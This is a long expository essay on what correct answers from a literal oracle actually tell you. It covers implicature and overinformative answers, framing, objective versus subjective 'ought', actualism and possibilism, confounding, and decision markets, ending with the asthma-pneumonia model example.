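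Comparisons also affect what counts as a reason. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question isn't fully specified until you say what you are contrasting the fact with. In his example, John has untreated syphilis and develops paresis, a complication that strikes only some untreated patients. If you ask why John developed it rather than Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis, the answer is that he had syphilis and they didn't. If you ask why John developed it rather than nine other untreated patients, there is no answer if the disease strikes such patients by chance. Anyone who wonders about the reason for the oracle's "no" is also asking a why-question, even though the oracle doesn't take them, and needs to settle the contrast first.

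Some questions don't make clear whether they call for one example or a complete list. A traveller who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper wants one shop, but a distributor who asks the same question may well need every shop. Linglib's *Questions/MentionSome.lean*, a page from an online library of linguistic theories written as code, takes the traveller example from Groenendijk and Stokhof. They first tried to treat a reply naming one shop as a partial answer, but that would also admit negative replies such as "not at the station", which narrow the search without telling the traveller where to go. *Mention some of all* explains the two interpretations by how speakers reason about each other's beliefs and intentions.

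If you ask the oracle what would go wrong in the new job and it names the commute, what should you think about the firm? Suppose that, unlike in the table, a bad commute and the firm's failure can occur together. Suppose also that the two are independent and that you think the firm has a 0.10 probability of failing.

- If the oracle lists everything that would go wrong, the firm is safe.
- If it gives one example, chosen at random when there are two, your credence in the firm's failure should fall to about 0.05.
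- If it always mentions the commute when it can, your credence should stay at 0.10.

These differences arise because replies that give only an example can overlap, like the announcements about the die that both covered a three and a four.

### Literal answers and helpful answers

People often answer both a question and the need behind it. Clark (1979) discusses the reply "Yes, she is—I'll get her", in which the first half answers the literal question and the second half responds to an indirect request. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an experiment in which Clark asked liquor-store employees whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than 5 dollars. They were more likely to give the price if the caller first said he wanted to buy some bourbon, and more likely to answer "yes" or "no" if he first said he had 5 dollars to spend.

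In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) studied this with invented scenes. In one, you are a bartender with iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A bare "no" would be true and complete. In the first experiment, 162 participants each typed replies to four of 30 such scenes. They most often offered the best substitute, which in this scene is the iced coffee, and rarely listed everything in stock.

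The second experiment recruited 130 people and used 12 scenes, each in two versions with the same alternatives but a different reason for asking. The alternatives people mentioned changed with the reason. A third of the replies offered just the item best suited to the questioner's purpose, and another third offered a wider choice of relevant items. Only 8% offered nothing beyond the "no". Another 13% fell into a mixed category that included explaining why the item was unavailable, which the oracle never does. The figures may overstate how forthcoming people are, because the experimenters had told everyone to be helpful. They also don't cover answers of "yes", since the item was never available.

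Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, model how people arrive at such replies. As Linglib's *Phenomena.Questions.Studies.HawkinsEtAl2025* reconstructs the model, it works in three steps:

1. The questioner has a decision to make and tends to choose the question whose literal answer would help most.
2. The respondent reasons back from the question to the decision. Someone who asks about iced tea probably wants iced tea, because someone who wanted coffee would have done better to ask about coffee.
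3. The respondent chooses a reply by weighing how useful it would be for that decision, how much it would tell the questioner, and how long it is.

For a customer who wants iced tea, the model uses ratings of about 96 out of 100 for iced tea, 57 for iced coffee, 36 for soda and 24 for Chardonnay. It predicts that 62% of replies will offer the best substitute, 22% will be a bare "no", and 14% will offer something merely of the same kind. Offering an unrelated item and listing everything each get less than 1%. People's replies came in much the same order, so a bare "no" was less unusual in these scenes than in the second experiment. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Hawkins and colleagues adjusted the model to the replies in each study. The resulting weight on usefulness was 0.96 for the iced-tea scenes and 0.29 for the scenes with two versions.

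If people answer like this, a bare "no" from a bartender is evidence that he has no iced coffee. Suppose you think there is an even chance that he has some, and that if he did, he would fail to mention it only one time in ten. After a bare "no", your credence that he has it should fall from 1/2 to 1/11. After a bare "no" from the oracle, it should stay at 1/2, because the oracle would not have mentioned the coffee either way.

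The philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. If an oracle answers literally, you can't rely on any implicature that depends on the speaker being helpful. If you ask whether some of your new colleagues will leave within a year, "yes" is true even if all of them will. If you ask whether the salary is at least 40,000 euros, "yes" doesn't suggest that it is close to 40,000. If you ask whether the job comes with a pension, "no" doesn't suggest that the firm offers nothing in its place. The absence of a warning isn't reassuring either. A friend who knew that the firm was about to collapse would surely warn you when you asked about the pension, but a literal oracle would only answer the question.

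A literal oracle answering a fixed question gives you fewer hints than a cooperative speaker would, but your inferences are safer. To draw an implicature correctly, you have to know what the speaker thinks you want, whether he wants you to have it, and how much trouble he will take. With the oracle, you only need to condition on the content of the answer. Croesus went wrong by interpreting the oracle's answer as if it came from a friend trying to help him, when the oracle was only obliged to tell the truth.

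### Lean beef and fatty beef

People rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than when it is described as "25% fat", although the two descriptions are equivalent. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the common explanation that "lean" has more pleasant associations, which would make the preference a mistake. Leong (2017) describes a related account in which "lean" leads people to think of favourable evidence first, and therefore of more of it.

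Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that it may be reasonable to prefer beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat". Even when two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances, a speaker can be more likely to choose one of them in some of those circumstances than in others. We tend to call a glass half empty after someone has drunk from it and half full after someone has poured into it. Similarly, a butcher may be more inclined to say "75% lean" when beef is usually fattier than that. Suppose you think there is an even chance that this beef is leaner than usual, and that butchers say "lean" rather than "fat" four times in five when it is and two times in five when it isn't. Hearing "75% lean" should then raise your probability that the beef is leaner than usual from 1/2 to 2/3.

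Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions *information equivalent* when you can't infer anything relevant to your decision from which one the speaker used. They present experimental evidence for this "leakage" account and argue that reacting differently to two descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are equivalent in this stronger sense.

Suppose you ask an oracle that says only "yes" or "no" either "Will at least three in four of the new staff stay?" or "Will at most one in four leave?" Both questions have the same answer, and you can't learn anything about the staff from your own choice of wording. If a "yes" to the question about staying cheers you up more than a "yes" to the question about leaving, you can't defend your reaction as Sher and McKenzie defend the beef buyer's. But if the recruiter had drafted the question, her choice of words might reflect something she knows.

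An oracle that answers in whole sentences raises a harder problem. "75% lean", for example, hints that beef is usually less lean, and the literature generally treats this hint as something listeners infer. Fisher's *Meaning and framing* (2020) uses such cases to examine where literal meaning ends and inference begins. If listeners only infer the hint, a truthful oracle could say "75% lean" about unusually fatty beef, which it couldn't do if the hint were part of the literal meaning.

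### When the question is evidence

A question can also inform the person answering it. Domaneschi, Romero and Braun (2017), in *Bias in polar questions*, found that English and German speakers choose between forms such as "Do you have a car?" and "Don't you have a car?" according to what they believed beforehand and what the situation suggests. *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)* describes Avoid Reverse, a principle proposed by Roelofsen and colleagues that people word yes-or-no questions to reduce the chance of being contradicted. An oracle would give the same reply to "Is the firm in trouble?" and "Isn't the firm in trouble?" because they divide the possibilities in the same way, but a colleague would gather from the second that you had heard something.

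Even a neutral follow-up question can suggest that an answer was wrong. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* reports that children do this when the questioner knows the right answer. The changes make sense if a person who knows where a sticker is hidden is less likely to question a correct guess than a wrong one. A follow-up from someone who doesn't know where the sticker is shouldn't suggest that the guess was wrong.

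Unlike the oracle, which already knows the answer, a fallible adviser can learn something from being asked, and this makes his credences harder to interpret. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and your adviser thinks they have equal chances. If you ask him whether the first will win, he may suspect that you have heard something in her favour and say 0.55, instead of his earlier credence of 0.5. If you had asked about the second, he might have said 0.55 for the same reason. The two answers add up to 1.10, but he would not be inconsistent, because each depends on a different piece of evidence.

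You also risk counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000. Half of the people who have it notice a symptom and ask their doctor about the disease, and so do 1% of the people who don't have it. A doctor who knows only that you asked should put your chance of having the disease at about 1 in 200. If you then raise that figure because of the symptom that made you ask, you count the symptom twice, since the doctor has already allowed for it.

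## What have you learned when the oracle says you should or should not do something?

If you have a job offer, you might prefer to ask the oracle, "Should I take it?" This could mean "Is taking it best given all the facts, including the ones I don't know?" or "Is taking it best given the evidence I have?" Philosophers call the first the **objective** "ought" and the second the **subjective** "ought", and they usually treat "ought" and "should" as equivalent.

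The act that the facts support can differ from the act that a person's evidence supports. *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) describes a hypothetical doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. All her evidence indicates that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but in fact A would kill him and B would cure him. Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore, hold that she ought to give B. Perspectivists, such as W. D. Ross, hold that she ought to give A. Other philosophers think that both are right, in different senses of "ought".

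Suppose the doctor asks the oracle, "Should I give A?" If the oracle uses "should" objectively, it says "no" and the patient can live. If it uses "should" subjectively, it says "yes", which is also true, and the patient dies. The subjective "yes" confirms only that she weighed her evidence correctly, so she learns nothing from it if she was already sure of that. The same could happen with the job, where you gave a probability of 0.60 to being better off. If you stand to gain as much as you stand to lose, your evidence favors taking it, and an oracle that used "should" subjectively would say "yes" even if the firm was about to fail.

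### Jackson's drug case

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who knows from the start that her safest option isn't the best one. Jill's patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose, for illustration, that a partial cure is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1000, and that A is certain to produce a partial cure.

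| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill asks the oracle, "Is A the best treatment?" and it truthfully answers "no". She already knew it would, because A isn't the best treatment in either column. Her credences therefore stay at 1/2 each, and A still has the highest expected value, even though the answer sounds like a warning against it. If she reacted by choosing between B and C at random, her expected value would fall from 80 to −450. With these values, she would need to be more than 98% sure which drug was the cure for that drug to have a higher expected value than A.

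She should have asked, "Is B the cure?" She could then give B if the answer was yes and C if it was no. Either way John would be completely cured, which would be worth 20 more than treating him with A.

Asking "Should I give A?" wouldn't have helped Jill, because she could already predict that the oracle would say "no" if it used "should" objectively and "yes" if it used it subjectively. "Should I give B?" is riskier. An objective answer would identify the cure, but a subjective answer would be "no" whichever drug was the cure, because B is a terrible gamble on her evidence. If Jill mistook a subjective "no" for an objective one, she would conclude that C was the cure and give it to John, with an even chance of killing him. Suppose she is 90% sure that the oracle uses "should" objectively. Hearing "no" should then raise her credence that C is the cure from 50% to only about 91%, and she should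 still give A.

The objective "ought" gives so little help here because it ranks the options without showing how far apart they are. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard on this point and gives the example of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, and if none is, the best choice given all the facts is to speed through. The driver still shouldn't, because a collision would be so much worse than a short delay. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be reasonable, even with the same probabilities and ranking of outcomes.

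A "no" can tell you something new without telling you what to do instead. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, describes Harry, a physician whose patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing, prescribe treatment F, or prescribe treatment G. He knows the possible outcomes of each choice but has no idea how likely they are. A reliable senior colleague tells him, without explaining why, that doing nothing would not maximise expected value.

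Unlike Jill, Harry has learned something, because he now knows that at least one other choice has a higher expected value than doing nothing, but he doesn't know which. The worst possible result is −30 if he does nothing, −110 with F and −160 with G, since either treatment could cost Renee the use of a hand. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would do nothing, to avoid the risk of a terrible outcome. This may be too cautious. To make the colleague's remark plausible, Smith supplies probabilities that give F an expected value of 7 and doing nothing −24, so Harry would do well to choose F if he knew them. But the remark would also have been true if G were the good treatment and F a disastrous one. So even if Smith is too cautious, Harry can't tell which treatment to switch to.

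### What an adviser means by "ought"

Objectivists agree that Jill would be to blame if she didn't give A, but deny that this means she ought to give it. Kiesewetter replies that rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill were a rational objectivist, she would have to reject A, because she knows it isn't the best drug. She would then accept an even chance of killing John for an even chance of curing his skin complaint. This is a good reason to think that people deciding what to do are asking about the subjective "ought". It is less clear that they want an adviser to tell them what they ought to do in that sense.

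Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a case that Derek Parfit adapted from Donald Regan. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and you don't know which. You have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten survive if you block the right one, and all ten drown if you block the wrong one. If you block neither, one drowns. You conclude that you ought to block neither. An adviser who knows where the miners are then tells you, "No, you ought to block shaft A."

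The adviser would be wrong if he meant what is best given your evidence, which favours blocking neither shaft. If he meant what is best given all the facts, he would be right but wouldn't be contradicting you, since you were talking about your evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that he clearly is contradicting you. They add a second adviser, who knows how the water will flow but not where the miners are. He sees that blocking shaft A would guarantee nine survivors, while leaving both shafts open would drown everyone if the miners were in B. He too says that you ought to block shaft A. This isn't best given your evidence, and it isn't best given all the facts either, because some other choice would save all ten.

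The case also produces a paradox. If the miners are in A, you ought to block A, and if they are in B, you ought to block B. Since they must be in one or the other, it seems to follow that you ought to block one of the shafts. But you ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q", is always valid. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that the paradox can be solved without denying this. Philosophers are still working on the problem, as in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2025).

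An oracle removes some of this difficulty because it knows all the facts, so what is best given its information is also best given the facts. You still need to know whether its answer is based on its own information or on yours.

Even when you know that the oracle uses "should" objectively, a "yes" may not tell you what to do if your question leaves part of the act open. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, discuss a version in which a hundred miners are all in shaft A, so you objectively ought to block shaft A. You can't do that without blocking a shaft, so they conclude that you objectively ought to block a shaft, just as you ought to go to France if you ought to go to Paris. An oracle that agreed with them would say "yes" to "Should I block a shaft?" But it would also have said "yes" if the miners had been in shaft B, so the answer wouldn't tell you where they are,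 and if you acted on it by blocking shaft B, you would drown all hundred. Muñoz and Spencer accept that a bare "yes" would be bad advice here.

*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), a reply to Muñoz and Spencer, argues instead that whether you should block a shaft depends on which one you would block. No benevolent, all-knowing adviser would recommend blocking a shaft if you were going to block the wrong one. An oracle that followed this view would be much more useful. If you had shaft A in mind when you asked, "yes" would mean the miners were in A and "no" would mean they were in B.

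Sometimes the missing detail doesn't matter. In another of Muñoz and Spencer's examples, an avalanche has trapped a hundred climbers in one of two caves. You have to choose which cave a rescue team will try first and whether to send snowmobiles. Without snowmobiles, ten more climbers will die on the way down, whichever cave the team tries first, so you can safely act on a "yes" to "Should I send snowmobiles?" without knowing where the climbers are.

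### Professor Procrastinate

In the mine, you might block the wrong shaft because you don't know where the miners are. In another well-known example, Professor Procrastinate knows what to do but wouldn't do it. A journal invites him to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version of the example to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, who also invented Harry's case. The version with the book comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986).

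When the question is whether Procrastinate should accept, Jackson and Pargetter say no. When it is whether he should accept and write the review, they say yes, even though he can't do that without accepting. The answers differ because the questions involve different options. The first is whether to accept or decline, and if he accepted, he would not in fact write the review. The second is which whole plan is best, and that is to accept and write. Jackson and Pargetter explain that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to" (quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, 2009).

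*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's explanation of how Procrastinate can avoid doing wrong, even though he can't both decline and accept. On their view, he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason would not hold, and he would not have had an obligation to decline.

Jackson and Pargetter are **actualists**. They judge an option by what would actually happen if the person chose it, including what he would do later. **Possibilists** hold that you ought to do an act if it is part of the best series of acts you could perform over your life. They think Procrastinate ought to accept, because he could then write the review, even though he wouldn't.

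The best argument for actualism is that doing what possibilists say you ought to do can produce the worst outcome. Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to agree to write the review, however much harm he would cause by not writing it. A friend who knew his habits would surely tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that good advice is sometimes false. If a contrary child always did the opposite of what you told him, and hundreds of lives depended on his turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right. This reply is reasonable for human advisers, but an oracle can't give false advice. If it used "should" as possibilists do, it would have to tell Procrastinate that he should accept, and he would never write the review.

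The best argument for possibilism is that actualism lets people escape obligations because of their own faults. Nothing prevents Procrastinate from writing the review. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme example: a murderer could kill nobody, but he will kill ten people later unless he kills one person now. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one person now. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he also ought to follow the plan of killing nobody, but some other actualists can't. In Smith's 1976 version of actualism, for example, Procrastinate ought to decline, and it isn't also true that he ought to accept and write.

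The same professor, with the same review to write, could therefore get three different pairs of answers.

| How the oracle uses "should" | "Should I accept?" | "Should I accept and write the review?" |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | No | Yes |
| Smith's 1976 actualism | No | No |
| Possibilism | Yes | Yes |

Whether a "no" means that a task isn't worth doing depends on whether the oracle takes your future failings into account. Suppose a journal invites you to review a book, and you think there is a 0.2 chance that the review isn't worth writing. If it is worth writing, you think there is an even chance that you would accept and never write it. You ask, "Should I accept?" and the oracle says "no". If the oracle is a possibilist, which ignores whether you would write the review, the review certainly isn't worth writing. An actualist would also say "no" if the review were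 worth writing but you wouldn't write it, which has a probability of 0.4. If the oracle is an actualist, the probability that the review isn't worth writing is therefore only 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

You could then ask, "Should I accept and write it?" If the oracle used "should" as Jackson and Pargetter do, a "yes" would mean that the review was worth writing and that you wouldn't write it. If it followed Smith's 1976 version, it would say "no" again and you would learn nothing more. It would be simpler to ask, "If I accepted, would I write the review?", because the answer doesn't depend on any theory of what people ought to do.

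The oracle's answer might also depend on whether a firm decision now would get the review written. Under Douglas Portmore's securitism, a plan counts as an option only if having the right intentions and attitudes now would ensure that you carried it out. If deciding now to accept and write would get the review written, a securitist oracle would tell you to accept, even if you were otherwise going to accept and do nothing. A "no" from this oracle would mean that the review wasn't worth writing or that no such decision would work.

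The job offer raises the same problem. Suppose you could avoid the ruinous commute by moving house, and would then be better off in the new job, but you would never move. If you asked "Should I take the job?", an actualist oracle would count the commute against the job and a possibilist oracle wouldn't. A "no" from the actualist would give you the same credences as the "no" to the original question. A "no" from the possibilist would let you rule out the commute as the reason, leaving credences of about 0.29 in the firm's failure and 0.71 in the promotion.

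## How can a correct answer mislead about causes?

Instead of asking the oracle what you should do about the job offer, you could ask about a thousand people who had similar offers. Suppose it says that 78% of those who accepted were content two years later, compared with 42% of those who declined. Both figures could be correct even if accepting made no difference to whether anyone was content, so they don't show that taking the job would make you more likely to be content.

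Suppose half of these people are easy-going. Easy-going people accept with probability 0.8, and the others accept with probability 0.2. Whatever they decide, easy-going people end up content with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3.

| Temperament | Accepted | Of these, content | Declined | Of these, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going (500) | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Not easy-going (500) | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
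| Everyone (1,000) | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

Four in five of the people who accepted are easy-going, compared with one in five of those who declined, and this difference accounts for the whole gap. If someone had made all thousand people accept, 600 would have been content, the same number as if someone had made them all decline.

Making people accept is an **intervention**, which sets a variable by one's own act. Observation only records the value that the variable took. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks an intervention:

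$$P(\text{content} \mid \text{accept}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

$$P(\text{content} \mid do(\text{accept})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

Both lines use the same chances of contentment, 0.9 and 0.3, but weight them differently. The upper line weights them by each temperament's share among people who accepted, and the lower line by its share among everyone. Statisticians call a common cause like temperament a confounder.

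A confounder can even make a harmful act look good. If the job made every person 0.1 less likely to be content, the oracle would report 68% for those who accepted and still 42% for those who declined. (These answers are about other people. An answer about your own choice, or one that helps to make itself true, raises further problems.)

### Reversed causation and selected cases

A correct answer can mislead when the outcome causes the act. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a treaty to cut carbon dioxide emissions that has no effect on them. When emissions rise, frightening changes in the climate lead voters to demand the treaty. Suppose emissions have an even chance of rising in each of many countries, and a country signs with probability 0.6 if they rise and 0.2 if they don't. An oracle would truthfully report that emissions rose in 75% of the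 countries that signed and 33% of those that didn't, so the treaty would look as if it had raised emissions.

You can rule out reversed causation by asking only about what happened after the act, but a hidden common cause may remain. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who hates a company's chief executive buys the company, and may intend to fire him and then ruin the company out of spite. The share price falls after the firing, so the fall can't have caused the firing. But the firing shows that the billionaire does bear the grudge, which would also lead him to ruin the company, so an incompetent chief executive ends up looking valuable.

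Selecting cases can lead to the same mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested letting people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's appeal. Dynomight supposes that an assistant reads the appeals first and passes on only those with at least an 80% chance of success. If you asked an oracle what share of the appeals Alexander reads succeed, the true answer would be at least 80%, even if most of the appeals submitted were hopeless. You would be wrong to infer that a hopeless appeal would probably succeed if he read it.

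### The backup assassin

You can avoid these statistical errors by asking what would have happened to the same person without the suspected cause, but the answer can still mislead you about causes. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician dead while a second assassin waits nearby, ready to fire if the first one doesn't. You ask the oracle, "Would he have died without this shot?" and it truthfully answers "yes". You would be wrong to conclude that the shot didn't kill him. Philosophers call this **pre-emption**, where one cause produces the outcome before another can.

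Whether the answer is useful depends on why you asked. A bodyguard who could have stopped only the first assassin learns what he needed to know, that stopping him wouldn't have saved the politician. But a court that took the same "yes" as a reason to acquit the first assassin would make a serious error.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause may be linked to its effect by a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose the second assassin puts his rifle away as soon as he hears the first shot. The politician's death then depends on the bullet already in the air, and that bullet depends on the first shot. So you could find the chain by asking the oracle about the bullet as well as the shot. This doesn't work if the second assassin also fires and his bullet would have arrived a moment later, because then the death doesn't depend on the first bullet at any stage,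 and you would have to ask whose bullet killed the politician.

### Markets that advise on decisions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels the trades and refunds the money unless a stated condition is met. A board considering whether to dismiss its chief executive could run one market on the share price if he goes and another on the share price if he stays. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using such "decision markets" in 1999 and calls government based on them futarchy.

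Even if these prices were as accurate as an oracle's answers, they would be conditional probabilities, like the 78% and the 42%. Anders_H illustrates this in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) with a market on whether North Korea will launch a nuclear attack on the United States, depending on whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush wins the 2016 election. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, and by stipulation the choice of president does not affect whether North Korea attacks in any of them.

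| What happens in North Korea | States in which Clinton wins | States in which Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim stays in power and doesn't attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack | 1 | 2 |

Clinton wins in three states of the world, one of which includes an attack, so accurate traders would put the risk of an attack at 1/3 if she wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Voters who followed these prices would elect Bush to avoid an attack, but the risk would be 2/7 whichever candidate an intervention put in office. Kim's survival is the confounder, because it makes both an attack and a Clinton victory more likely.

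One remedy is to run separate markets for a world where Kim survives and a world where he falls. Under either candidate, the risk is then 1/2 if Kim survives and 0 if he falls, and weighting these by 4/7 and 3/7 gives the correct 2/7. Anders_H doubts that this is practical, because the number of markets multiplies with each confounder and people may not agree on what the confounders are.

Hanson recognized the problem early, listing "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties in his slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices don't reflect. In Anders_H's example, that information is Kim's fate, which influences the voters but isn't yet known to the traders. Hanson would therefore let the market make the decision, or let the decision-makers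 trade on what they know, and announce clearly when the decision is coming. Anders_H also recommends an absolute commitment to let market prices determine the decision.

### Two coins

Dynomight returned to the subject in 2025 with a case meant to show that letting market prices determine the decision isn't enough. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. For each coin, people trade contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. A day before the close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

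Before the announcement, a contract on B is worth almost $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. A buyer who pays 90 cents can gain 10 cents and has little to lose, even though B is slightly less likely than A to land heads. Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, set up this market. The price of coin B soon went to 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

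This didn't lead to a bad decision, because everyone knew what B was by the time trading closed. So Dynomight changed the rules. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. He closes the market if it is 1 and reveals which kind of coin B is if it is 2. The market is now as likely to close before the announcement as after it.

Suppose B has the higher price before the announcement. The organiser will then flip B if it is the heads coin (probability 0.59), or if it is the tails coin and the market closes early (probability 0.41 × 1/2 = 0.205). A contract on B is therefore worth 0.59/(0.59 + 0.205), or about 74 cents, compared with 60 for A, so B does have the higher price. If the market closes early, the organiser will flip the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss can be larger. If B had just a 45% chance of being the heads coin,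 its contract would be worth about 62 cents, still more than A's.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that the prices are badly biased under both sets of rules. He blames the order of events, because traders set prices before information arrives and someone decides. He proposes holding a separate market just before each time a decision might be made, with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. A contract on flipping B now would pay only if the organiser flipped B before learning anything more, so it would be worth 59 cents, less than A's 60. Waiting would be better than either flip. If the announcement were certain to come and the delay did no harm, the chance of heads after waiting would be 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%.

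Hanson's remedy therefore works for the coins. It is harder to apply when the traders have different information, because they then learn from one another's trades up to the last minute. Dynomight's 2022 essay shows why this matters. Suppose Alexander reads only appeals whose price ends above 25%, and you think an appeal priced at 30% has a 20% chance. If you are right, other traders will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25%, and the organiser will cancel your bet. If you are wrong, the bet will probably stand and you will lose. People who think the price is too high therefore don't bet against it, so it stays too high. Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying traders more for information just beforehand. That should reduce the bias, but he wants laboratory experiments to test which rules are robust.

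The Manifold newsletter objects that the coin market was artificial, since real decision-makers never know the exact odds and rarely get a decisive announcement just before they choose. The first objection is weak, because traders would also overprice B if they thought its chance was somewhere around 59%. The second is better, but boards often read an audit the night before they vote. The newsletter also describes a match in which traders used conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one user and won 4–3. Random play would win half of such matches, so this is very little evidence that the markets work.

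### Deciding at random

Randomising removes a confounder without anyone having to identify it. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, you refund all the bets and decide however you like, including by looking at the prices. On 20, you toss a coin to decide and the bets stand. If people with job offers did this, the bets would stand only for those who had accepted or declined on a coin toss. Easy-going people would be equally common in both groups, so both prices should be 60 cents. But you would have to leave one decision in twenty to chance, which Dynomight hopes NATO won't do when it considers a no-fly zone.

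Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise adopt, because he thinks dropping a change at random is much less expensive than making one at random. He expects these rejections to give good estimates of what happens without a change.

In the job example, the wording of the contract matters. Suppose someone randomly stops 25 of the 500 people who would have accepted the job. About 78% of those 25 will be content without it, the same share as among the people who took it, which correctly suggests that the job has no effect. But a contract that covers everyone who doesn't take the job combines these 25 with the 500 who declined by choice, so its price rises only from 42 to about 44 cents. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on a random decision, and in this example it would. The problem is smaller if traders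 are almost certain that a change will go through, because nearly all rejections are then random.

Forecasters may also need randomisation to keep them honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. The company will choose whichever looks better after his report and pay him for how much he improved the forecast for that option.

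- If he reports honestly, the company chooses wind. He hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so he earns nothing.
- If he corrects the forecast for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. His expected score is then 2/9, and the company has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

Chen and colleagues show that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes such a market, in which a forecaster's expected payoff is the same as if each option had its own ordinary prediction market. The chance of choosing a bad option can be tiny, but the bets on it must then be scaled up to match. In Dynomight's version, Alexander reads one in ten of the low-priced appeals and multiplies the stakes on those by ten. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic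 Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that very small probabilities make the payments highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses.

The company can avoid randomising if it asks a single expert only which option to choose. Chen and colleagues prove that, at least if the company wants to maximise expected value, it can reward the expert so that he does best by naming the option the company would prefer. It is therefore easier to design rewards for an honest recommendation than for honest forecasts of what each option would do.

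### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided against using the most accurate model, a neural network, because they couldn't check it for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again with a type of model that people can read and correct.

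Unlike in the job example, asthma did affect the outcome here, by getting patients into intensive care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 20% would die with ordinary care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. If a doctor asks the oracle, "Would these patients be more likely to die if they didn't have asthma?", the true answer is "yes", since their risk would rise from 5% to 10%. This answer is correct but concerns an intervention on the wrong variable, because the hospital can't remove anyone's asthma. The hospital is deciding what care to give, so it should ask how many of these patients would die without intensive care.

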